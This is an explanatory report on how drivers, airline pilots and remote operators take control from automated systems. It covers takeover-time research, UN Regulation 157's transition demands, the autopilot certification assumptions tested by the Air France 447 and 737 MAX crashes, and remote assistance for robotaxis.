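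There is much less evidence on how well drivers take over than on how quickly they do. All 36 papers that Soares and colleagues reviewed report takeover times, but only nine report time to collision (the time until the car would hit something if nothing changed) and only eight report crash rates. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out and found no accepted standard among them. Some of the indicators conflict. Researchers often treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but a driver can achieve one by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may endanger the vehicle behind.

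The choice of measure affects which designs look useful. Alerts that indicate the direction of a hazard did not shorten takeover times in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues. These alerts may still help a driver look the right way and choose the better lane, but an experiment that times only the driver's first action would miss that benefit.

### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval rules for automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions, in practice mostly motorways. The UN's treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

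The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must issue one as soon as it detects an unplanned event that it cannot handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does not respond. The table below gives the sequence for a car at 130 km/h whose driver does nothing.

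| Time after the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Suspends films, games and other activities on its screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 s | Escalates the demand |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
| About 19 s at the earliest | Comes to a stop, if it brakes at 4.0 m/s² from its original speed |

The 10 seconds is the minimum time the car must wait before it starts to stop, although people sometimes describe it as the driver's time budget. The regulation sets no maximum wait, and the driver can still take control during the manoeuvre. After a severe failure, the car may start stopping immediately.

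At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop. For a planned event, it must therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres ahead, unless it slows down while waiting. At 60 km/h, the original limit, about 200 metres would be enough.

An unplanned obstacle may be closer than that when the sensors first detect it. Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects a closed lane 300 metres ahead. At constant speed it would get there in 8.3 seconds, before the waiting period ends. The regulation deals with this by requiring the system to keep operating after it issues the demand. The car may slow down, and it must brake or swerve by itself if a collision becomes imminent. If it starts to slow at 2 m/s² as soon as it issues the demand, it reaches the closed lane after about 13 seconds, at about 37 km/h.

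A slow response should be less dangerous under the regulation than in many takeover experiments. In all six experiments behind one predictive model of takeover time, two crashed vehicles blocked the lane and the time budget ran until the participant's car would reach them, so a driver who was too slow would hit them. A car that meets the regulation should stop for the wreck even if the driver never responds, so a late takeover should normally delay the car rather than cause a crash. After a severe failure, however, the system may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements.

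The main proposal of Liang and colleagues is that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over, add a buffer and time the request accordingly. The rules also limit this approach for unplanned events, because the car can't issue a request before it has detected the problem, and under the regulation it may not wait once it has. The car can still adapt by slowing down more for a driver who is holding a tablet than for one who is watching the road. For a planned exit, it can issue the request earlier if the driver is distracted.

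### How many drivers exceed ten seconds

Average takeover times can obscure the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Liang and colleagues note that individual times typically have a long tail of slow responses. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the takeover time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution fitted their 520 mean takeover times better than a normal one. They did not have the individual times, so applying the distribution to individual drivers is an assumption.

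To calculate the share of drivers slower than a time *t*, one first converts the mean and the standard deviation (SD) into the parameters of the logarithm:

σ² = ln(1 + SD² ÷ mean²)

μ = ln(mean) − σ² ÷ 2

share slower than *t* = 1 − Φ((ln *t* − μ) ÷ σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With an assumed mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, σ is 0.472 and μ is 0.987. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, which is 2.78σ above μ, so about 0.3 per cent of drivers would take longer than 10 seconds. If the mean and standard deviation both double, the share rises to about 9 per cent.

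| Assumed mean and standard deviation | Slower than 5 s | Slower than 7 s | Slower than 10 s | Slower than 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s and 1.5 s | 9.4% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 3 s and 3 s | 15% | 7.6% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 6 s and 3 s | 56% | 29% | 9.4% | 1.5% |

Doubling the average takeover time multiplies the number of drivers who take longer than 10 seconds by about 35. Greater variation also raises that number substantially, even if the average stays at 3 seconds. The result also depends on the distribution used. With the values in the first row, about 2,700 drivers in a million would exceed 10 seconds under the lognormal distribution, but fewer than two in a million would under a normal one.

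Doubling the mean and the standard deviation together is a reasonable assumption. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between them, so conditions that slow the average driver usually also make response times vary more. A standard deviation of half the mean is also realistic, since the experiment with the 60-second countdown had a mean of 19.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

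Under Regulation 157, the car may begin an automatic stop if the driver takes longer than 10 seconds to take over. If a fleet issued 10,000 transition demands in a day and every car began its stop at exactly 10 seconds, there would be about 27 automatic stops with the takeover times in the first row of the table and about 940 with those in the last row. Some of these drivers would take over before the car came to a standstill, but the others would leave it stationary on a motorway, perhaps in a traffic lane. The proportion of slow takeovers therefore partly determines how often cars end up in the positions that Kröger and Brettin regard as least safe.

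### Are simulator volunteers unusually alert?

Nearly all this evidence comes from driving simulators, and it may not apply to a car owner who has used the same system every day for a year. Volunteers know that something is likely to happen. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, list this among the limitations of the meta-analysis and warn that individual times could be much longer than the published means.

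Repeated testing makes the problem worse. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants went through several conditions. Suppose people need 3.5 seconds for their first takeover and 2.5 seconds for each later one. An experiment with five takeovers per person would report an average of 2.7 seconds, but an owner who has not received a request for months probably responds more like a participant on the first trial. Reported averages may also leave out people who never responded, because they have no takeover time.

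Other features of simulators could make people slower than they would be on the road. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may respond more slowly in a simulator because they sense little danger. The simulator's realism had no significant effect in their model, but this offers limited reassurance because the most realistic category combined 40 studies in moving simulators with only five in real cars. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave participants no other task. Such experiments are therefore a poor guide to how distracted drivers respond.

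Liang and colleagues cite the largest set of road data in these reviews, a 2019 analysis by Favarò and others of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang's team calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the simulator average.

But manufacturers usually have trained test drivers watch the road in their development cars, so these drivers were probably more alert than simulator volunteers playing a game. The figures suggest that a person who is ready to intervene can do so in about a second on a real road, though they provide little information about a customer who has been answering email for half an hour. The sceptic's objection therefore still applies to the slowest responses, which matter most. The simulator results are more reliable for comparisons, such as whether a handheld phone slows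 people down, than for setting the number of seconds a car should allow. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget or the likelihood of a crash.

### Drowsy and sleeping drivers

A driver who only has to be available for a request to take over may become drowsy, especially on a long, monotonous drive. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can come from hard mental work or long periods of passive monitoring. Drowsiness dulls the senses and slows movement. Fatigue, which can occur without sleepiness, can also make it harder for the driver to understand the traffic again.

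Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their model because many papers did not report it. The closest evidence comes from five or fewer studies in which participants had their eyes closed before the takeover and took 1.19 seconds longer on average than alert participants with no other task. The delay after real sleep is probably longer, because participants with their eyes closed in a laboratory may still be awake and waiting for the alarm.

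A few sleeping drivers could outnumber all the other slow ones. In the first row of the lognormal table, about 0.3 per cent of drivers need more than 10 seconds. If one driver in 100 were asleep and did not respond within that time, the share who miss the 10 seconds would rise to about 1.3 per cent, and sleepers would account for roughly four-fifths of it. Better alerts for drivers who are awake would make little difference to the total.

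Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to monitor the driver before any request. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also look for signs of availability, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds, it must give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand.

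If a driver falls asleep just after the car has confirmed that they are available, a system that uses every allowance in full can take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 seconds and wait another 10 after the transition demand. The minimal risk manoeuvre then begins 55 seconds after the driver fell asleep, or later if the manufacturer has chosen a longer wait. At 130 km/h, the car travels about two kilometres in 55 seconds. It can normally drive that distance by itself, but if a severe failure occurs on the way, the driver will be asleep and not ready to take over.

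## Handing control to pilots on the flight deck

A car that meets Regulation 157 should stop by itself if its driver sleeps through the takeover request. An airliner's autopilot has no comparable fallback, apart from some automatic landing systems that can carry on after a fault. When the autopilot can't continue, it returns control to the pilots, and the aeroplane keeps flying at several hundred kilometres an hour whether or not they are ready.

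Pilots have some advantages over drivers. They train for failures, normally work in pairs, and in cruise have about ten kilometres of altitude in which to recover. Regulators rely on these advantages when they approve an autopilot. In three fatal crashes since 2009, the pilots responded differently from how designers and regulators had expected.

### What an autopilot does when it cannot continue

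An autopilot moves the aeroplane's control surfaces to hold a height, heading or path that the pilots have selected. To do this, it needs measurements of speed, height and attitude (the aeroplane's angle to the horizon). *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on getting autopilots approved, lists system failures, sensor failures and unusual accelerations among the reasons for an autopilot to disconnect automatically.

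Sometimes the autopilot reverts to a simpler mode instead of switching off. For example, if it loses the radio signal that guides it down to a runway, it might keep holding its heading and rate of descent. Pilots can easily miss this reversion because the aeroplane still flies steadily, even though it is no longer being guided towards the runway. US rules therefore require cockpit displays to show the current mode and any reversion.

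On many modern airliners, computers interpret the pilot's stick movements and prevent some dangerous manoeuvres. If the computers lose reliable data, they may switch to a control law with fewer of these protections, just when the pilot has to start flying by hand.

When an autopilot disconnects, each pilot must receive a visual warning and an audible one that is distinct from every other cockpit warning. The sound continues until a pilot silences it, for instance with the disconnect button on the control wheel. According to the trade-press article *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (AIN, 2006), regulators strengthened the alerts after accidents and incidents involving cockpit automation, because the earlier standards allowed a failure to produce only subtle clues. The warning means that a pilot must take over, but it does not indicate why the autopilot disconnected.

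The handover can also disturb the aeroplane. An autopilot may be holding a steady force against an imbalance, and when it disengages, the aeroplane can lurch. In normal conditions, US rules allow only a minor disturbance. In rare conditions or after a failure, the disturbance may be large enough to cause non-fatal injuries, but controlling it must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The FAA asks designers to have the system alert the crew before it disengages if a large disturbance is likely, a principle it calls "bark before bite".

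The early alert matters, for example, when ice builds up on the wings and gradually changes how the aeroplane flies. The autopilot compensates, and the FAA warns that this can hide the change until the autopilot disconnects. A pilot may then have to take over an aeroplane that handles much worse than it did an hour earlier.

### The reaction times assumed in certification

To check that a fault in the autopilot is survivable, the manufacturer introduces one during a test flight or in a simulator. The test pilot recognises the effect, waits for a set reaction time and then recovers. The FAA's guidance gives these waiting times:

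| Phase of flight | Wait between recognition and recovery |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Manoeuvring, such as a turn | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | None |

The times depend on how attentive the FAA expects the pilot to be. In cruise the pilot may be reading a chart or talking to a controller, whereas on approach the FAA assumes careful monitoring. These assumptions go back to at least 1968, when the agency told test pilots to wait three seconds after becoming aware of a malfunction (FAA, 1968). The agency now lists *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (FAA, 2014) as the active version.

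These pilot response times are measured from when the pilot recognises the problem, so they are not comparable with drivers' takeover times, which are measured from the takeover request. For a fault that suddenly drives a control surface to its limit, the FAA normally expects recognition to take at least one second and the first correction to come at least four seconds after the fault in cruise, or at least two seconds after it on approach.

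A slow drift can take much longer to notice. The FAA accepts that in cruise, pilots may not recognise a gradual roll for a significant time unless the aeroplane has an alert for excessive bank. If the pilot takes 30 seconds to notice the roll, the correction comes after 33 seconds, and the assumed 3-second reaction time is less than a tenth of the total.

### What the delay is meant to prove

The test shows that the pilot can still recover the aeroplane after a fault has gone uncorrected for a short time. The pilot must then be able to return it to a normal attitude under full manual control, without a dangerous manoeuvre or excessive force on the controls.

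If a faulty autopilot rolls the aeroplane at 5 degrees per second from level flight, and the pilot takes one second to recognise the fault, the bank reaches 20 degrees before the pilot corrects it in cruise and 10 degrees on approach. Both should be manageable. At 20 degrees per second, the bank would reach 80 degrees in cruise, and the manufacturer would probably have to limit how far or how fast the autopilot can move the controls. Designers who assume a longer delay must therefore make the autopilot's possible faults milder.

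Pilots have less time to take over close to the ground. On a normal 3-degree approach at 140 knots, an aeroplane descends about 12 feet per second. From 80 feet, it would reach the ground in six to seven seconds if it did not level off. An autopilot that is not fail-passive therefore has a minimum height for use on approach, typically 50 feet or twice the height lost in recovering from its worst fault, whichever is greater. If recovery would lose 40 feet, the pilots must disconnect the autopilot by 80 feet.

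The guidance refers manufacturers to a companion document for how to measure height loss. The active edition of that document is the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes Including Change 1* (2018).

These tests are good evidence about the aeroplane but much weaker evidence about its crew, because they do not measure how quickly airline pilots react. A test pilot who deliberately waits three seconds must know that the fault is part of a test and what to do when the wait ends. An airline pilot has to work out what is wrong and what to do during the same few seconds.

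### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres.

Air France Flight 447 was cruising at about 35,000 feet with the autopilot on. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots at the controls. The airspeed measurements then became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes (the forward-facing tubes that sense airspeed), according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The flight control system rejected the speed data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and reverted to a control law with fewer protections. The Flight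 Safety Foundation, an independent aviation safety organisation, says the system reacted as designed.

| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying announces that he has the controls. The aeroplane rolls right, and he steers left and raises the nose. |
| 11 s | The other copilot remarks that they have lost the speeds. |
| 31 s | The left speed display becomes correct again. The aeroplane has climbed to about 37,000 feet. |
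| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins. The pilot flying raises the nose again. |
| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The climb ends soon afterwards at about 38,000 feet. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aeroplane is at about 35,000 feet and falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end. |

A wing stalls and loses much of its lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The pilot flying lowered it several times after his colleague asked him to descend, but raised it again when the continuous warning began. By the time the captain returned, the angle of attack was above 40 degrees.

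This handover was excellent in terms of takeover time, as the pilot flying took control almost at once, well inside the three seconds that the FAA allows in cruise. But within ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees, from about 2.5 degrees before the disconnection. Raising the nose created the danger, so a faster response would not have helped.

The original fault was also brief, with the left display wrong for only 29 seconds and all three speeds agreeing again after about a minute. Keeping the nose and the thrust close to their earlier settings would probably have kept the aeroplane flying safely in the meantime. That would have given the pilots time to diagnose the fault, but it requires pilots to resist making large corrections while alarms are sounding.

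The stall warning later became misleading. It sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped because all the measured speeds had become invalid, although the aeroplane was still deeply stalled. About 35 seconds later, the pilot flying lowered the nose, which reduced the angle of attack. The speeds became valid again and the warning restarted. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was making things worse, but nobody can know whether this crew did.

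The evidence on training as a remedy is mixed. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a news summary, the BEA found that neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and that neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or with questionable speed indications. But the BEA's own training records list a simulator exercise on doubtful airspeed for both copilots within the six months before the accident, and the pilot flying had done his four months before it. They probably lacked practice specifically at cruising height, where the aeroplane handles differently. Still, neither asked for the procedure when they needed it, despite the recent exercise.

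### The response that Boeing assumed for the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off, a Lion Air flight in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moves the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack is too high.

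Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with a failure of MCAS. Such a failure differed from an autopilot disconnection because MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, compares the response Boeing expected with what the crews did in the accidents.

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS acted on a high reading from either of two angle-of-attack sensors, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop the stabiliser moving with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved it again five seconds later. Two cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

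| What Boeing assumed | What the crews faced |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement | It came amid several other alerts and conflicting instrument readings |
| Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls | They did so with the trim switches, but MCAS then moved the stabiliser again |
| Pilots would recognise a continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it | The movement came in bursts of up to about ten seconds, with pauses between them |

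Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column become heavier and saw the nose drop. The tests did not reproduce the false sensor reading that set off MCAS on the accident flights. That reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of an approaching stall, and made the speeds and altitudes shown on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The crews had to deal with these warnings and the stabiliser movement at the same time.

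Boeing expected pilots to respond in time to an unwanted activation of MCAS, so it classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A more severe classification would have brought stricter design requirements. In the NTSB's account, Boeing expected "immediate" action from the pilots but did not specify a number of seconds.

The Lion Air aeroplane that crashed had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. After several nose-down movements, the captain of that earlier flight used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on to their destination using manual trim. On the flight that crashed, the crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.

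The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them soon after MCAS moved the stabiliser a second time. This was the right step, but it did not save them because the aeroplane was already badly out of trim and hard to control. The pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight data show brief electric trim movements about 32 seconds before impact, which suggest that someone had turned the switches back on. MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more.

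One crew landed safely, which proves that pilots could manage the fault. That is not enough to support Boeing's assumption, because a safety case has to hold for nearly every crew. Of the three crews, one applied the expected remedy late, one applied it too late and one apparently never applied it. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed, and added that the safety recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions.

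### Surprise and competing alarms

Pilots in these accidents had to diagnose the fault while flying the aeroplane by hand. On Air France 447, the second copilot spent about seven seconds reading out failure messages in a disorganised way. The NTSB compares the 737 MAX accidents with this case and cites the BEA's finding that the crew could not quickly identify the problem or connect it with the right procedure from messages that appeared one after another.

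Research cited by the NTSB suggests two reasons why pilots find it difficult to take control in an emergency. Emergencies are stressful, and pilots get little chance to practise for them compared with normal flying. Several competing alerts can also overload pilots and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. Each alert may be correct and useful by itself, but one faulty sensor can set off warnings in every system that uses its data, and the pilots must work backwards from the warnings to the sensor.

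Surprise also slows people down, but the half-second delay that Zhang and colleagues found among drivers would rarely matter in cruise. The accidents suggest that surprise does more harm by affecting which action a pilot chooses, which an assumed reaction time does not account for.

A more realistic test would give ordinary airline crews an unannounced fault, with all the alarms it would trigger, and record how many crews take the right action first. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry found no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design, and found the existing qualitative methods unsatisfactory. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed but that certification still did not require them. It asked the FAA to develop tools for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, and standards for displays that direct a crew to the most urgent action.

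This would make certification slower and more expensive, and no test can include every combination of faults. But a single false sensor reading set off each of the 737 MAX accidents. A manufacturer that simulated such a reading, with all its effects in the cockpit, would have put its test pilots in much the same situation as the crews.

### Waking a resting pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly during cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. A pilot might then have to take control within a minute of waking. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed this idea, known as extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

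Pilots on two-person crews may already take short naps in their seats. EASA guidance limits a nap to 45 minutes. The pilot should then have 20 minutes before taking control to recover from *sleep inertia*, the grogginess and slower thinking that follow waking. Under the new proposal, the pilot would rest for 120 to 150 minutes.

The project ran two simulator experiments. In an Airbus A320 simulator, researchers studied sleep inertia, fatigue and boredom, including how a crew dealt with an engine fire after cutting a rest period short. They found no difference between these crews and crews who had not been in single-pilot flight, and no effect of sleep inertia on performance. Rutten and colleagues treat these results cautiously because the experiment had few participants. They cite earlier research suggesting that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

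With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. If sleep inertia made one pilot in ten commit a serious error, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of no such errors among ten woken pilots. The result therefore gives no strong reason to shorten the recovery period.

The crews reported difficulty working together again after an interrupted rest, partly because the returning pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. This problem does not depend on sleepiness. The pilot flying has to brief the returning pilot while handling the emergency, which adds work at first. The researchers had not given the crews a procedure for this briefing, and a good one might reduce the problem.

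The second experiment used an Airbus A350 simulator to test how pilots managed failures and emergencies while alone. Most participants had difficulty keeping to the recovery period, and several thought a fixed period was unworkable, especially when the woken pilot was the captain. In a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake after the resting pilot came back. Pilots who ended the rest period early because they expected the emergency to grow had a lower workload than those who waited.

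A second pilot who returns after 20 minutes can be a great help with a sick passenger or a planned diversion, but would be far too late in an emergency like that of Air France 447. That flight lasted 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, about an eighth of the 35 minutes that sleep inertia may last. The captain came back within a minute of his colleague's first call, but the aeroplane was already falling. Rutten and colleagues therefore conclude that a lone pilot facing a sudden change of speed or attitude would need an aircraft system or procedure that helps choose the right action and check it.

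EASA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that, with current cockpits, the concept is as safe as flying with two pilots. Its main concerns were incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks and physiological needs such as toilet breaks. The agency now plans to develop and evaluate more advanced cockpit technology in normal two-pilot flights first.

IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further than EASA and argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. EASA's finding concerns only today's cockpits and leaves open whether a future design could pass. Both the federation and the manufacturers have an interest in the outcome, since pilots' jobs are at stake and the manufacturers have aircraft to sell.

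### Handovers that leave no accident record

Accidents give a distorted picture of how well pilots take over. Investigators write hundreds of pages about one failed handover, while a pilot who successfully takes control after the autopilot disconnects may leave only a line in a maintenance log. The first Lion Air crew dealt with a serious fault and reported the alerts to an engineer after landing, but their success became widely known only because the next flight crashed.

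It is quite possible that pilots handle the great majority of autopilot disconnections well. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would need to know how many disconnections took place, and the NTSB's report on the 737 MAX doesn't give that number. Flight recorders could provide the data. The recorder on Air France 447 stored about 1,300 types of measurement, including when the autopilot disconnected.

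Even a long record of success would prove less than it seems to. If pilots handle *n* independent disconnections without a single accident, the highest accident rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

3 ÷ *n*.

Showing that fewer than one handover in 100,000 ends in an accident would therefore take about 300,000 disconnections without one.

The total would also mix easy handovers with hard ones. Suppose only 100 of those 300,000 disconnections involved a loss of airspeed data at high altitude. Even if all 100 ended safely, the accident rate for that situation could still be as high as 3 per cent. A useful count would sort disconnections by cause, phase of flight and number of simultaneous alerts, and record both what the pilot did in the first minute and whether the aeroplane landed safely.

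## Asking a remote operator about a stopped vehicle

When a driverless taxi's software cannot continue, the car slows or stops and sends a request to a remote operator, who may be on another continent. Unlike a driver or pilot, the operator has usually not been following the journey and must use cameras and sensor data to work out what the car has come across.

Much of the public information about remote operators' work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its remote staff can only offer information or advice. If nobody answers, the truck should make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

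### From the question to the restart

The software first has to turn its uncertainty into a question that a person can answer. In a case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car sent a remote agent a question about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals, and the agent wrongly replied "No". Cars from Motional, a robotaxi developer, send a proposed plan with information about the scene. The form of the question limits what the operator can tell the car. An operator who receives a yes-or-no question about a parked van may have no quick way to add that a police officer is waving traffic into the other lane.

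Many requests for help never lead to a hold. According to Waymo, its cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, and the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

The request then needs an operator. Waymo's system matches each request with an available agent certified for that type of question, and the agent returns to a shared pool afterwards. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests but can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it. If every suitable operator is busy, the request waits, as happened at Waymo during the San Francisco blackout. Tandon and colleagues point out that police officers and firefighters often have to go through remote assistance to override a stopped car, so they may face the same wait.

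Operators may also have to drop other work when a request arrives. In interviews for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), one expert said that remote operation is profitable only if operators use their waiting time for tasks such as monitoring the fleet. However, an operator in the middle of another task will probably take longer to respond.

The operator then studies the scene. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows its staff what the car's sensors detect, including sound, and the car's planned actions. Motional's staff see only the outside of the car, which protects passengers' privacy but prevents staff from seeing a problem in the cabin.

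The car checks the answer against its current surroundings before acting on it. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route. All seven companies claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. This claim is more plausible for suggested paths than for statements about what an object is. A car can measure whether a path is clear, but if it could reliably verify what the object is, it would not have needed to ask.

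When a problem can't be solved remotely, Motional's car stays in its minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone to help in person.

### Network delay and decision time

The hold time after a request is the sum of several delays:

hold time = finding an operator + sending the pictures + studying the scene and answering + returning the answer + checking it and moving off.

Network latency is the time information takes to travel between the car and the operator. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. These figures exclude the time to assign a request, review it and issue a response. Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including these steps, is "a matter of seconds", but does not say how many.

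An overseas centre therefore adds about 0.2 seconds to a round trip. This adds little to the wait for an answer, as the table shows. The operator's response time in the table is an assumed figure, the same for both places.

| Assumed situation | American centre | Overseas centre | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator free, answers in 5 s | 5.3 s | 5.5 s | 3.8% |
| Operator free, answers in 20 s | 20.3 s | 20.5 s | 1.0% |
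| 60 s in a queue, then 20 s to answer | 80.3 s | 80.5 s | 0.2% |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey stresses that Waymo's latency is two-thirds higher overseas than domestically and treats this as a safety risk. The comparison is correct, but it is little help in estimating how long a stopped car will wait. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

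Lost connections probably affect hold time much more than latency does. If one request in 100 loses its connection and the car then waits 20 minutes for a field crew, the average hold grows by 12 seconds, which is 60 times the latency difference between Waymo's two types of centre. A company could therefore reduce its average latency and still leave cars standing for longer if it lost more connections.

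Milliseconds matter more when the operator is steering, or when the answer depends on traffic that is still moving.

### Forms of answer

An operator can confirm a fact, choose a path, draw one or drive the car. Each task is usually harder than the one before, because the operator has to supply more of the solution.

| Form of answer | Operator's workload | Dependence on the connection | Typical error |
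|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Low: judge one fact | A recent picture and a short reply | Misreading the scene |
| Choice of a proposed path | Moderate: compare the path with the scene | A recent picture and a short reply | Accepting a plausible but poor proposal |
| Drawn waypoints | Higher: find a route and judge the gaps | Clear pictures, with short interruptions tolerable | Misjudging distance or width |
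| Remote driving | Highest: watch and control the car continuously | Continuous video and control with little delay | Steering or braking too late, or too much |

These entries are inferred from what each task requires, not measured. A difficult yes-or-no question could take more thought than an easy path.

The simplest requests to Waymo's agents include checking whether a car is occupied or clean, and harder ones involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. Motional's agents can approve the car's plan or suggest another. For example, an agent might suggest that the car change lanes twice to get past a blocked pick-up area instead of waiting for it to clear. Approving the car's plan is quicker, but an agent who sees a reasonable-looking plan may be less inclined to look for a better one.

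Waypoints are points the operator marks on the road for the car to pass through. Placing them requires a good sense of space, which is hard to get from a screen. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) cites 2001 research in which remote observers who relied on video were poor at orienting themselves and identifying objects. Cameras and displays have improved greatly since then, so the size of the problem may have changed.

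Nobody had systematically compared such interfaces before *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 23 people guided automated vehicles past road works using path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance, with up to four vehicles requesting help at the same time. The design is well suited to comparing usability because each participant tried all three methods, but the study is too small to find rare mistakes. Even if each participant had answered 20 requests perfectly, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 460, or about 0.65 per cent.

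In remote driving, delay affects control. At 50 km/h, a car travels about seven metres during a half-second signal round trip, before counting the operator's reaction time. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph (16 km/h), at which the car travels just over two metres in the same time. Its operators may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and only after everything else has failed. Tesla allows remote driving so that operators can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field crew or first responder.

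Waymo says it does not use remote driving, but it has built a tool that would let a specially trained agent have a stopped car creep from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with fixed steering angles. At that speed, 20 metres takes about 22 seconds. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Whether the tool counts as assistance under the test Shi and colleagues propose depends on whether the car's software still plans the movement or only carries it out.

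Hans and Walter argue that remote driving is better than remote assistance for long stretches that the software cannot handle, such as several miles without lane markings. A remote assistant can help with a local problem but cannot take over the whole driving task. But remote driving needs a stable network, so the area where it works can be split into disconnected parts. They expect remote assistance to work better where coverage is weak.

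It makes sense for a stopped vehicle to first request the simplest kind of answer that could solve the problem. But every failed attempt lengthens the hold, so an operator who can see that a lane is completely blocked should be able to skip the simple questions.

### What companies disclose

The companies' letters and later correspondence with Markey's office provide the following information. The latency figures are one-way.

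| Company | Where remote staff work | Latency | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median of 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No |
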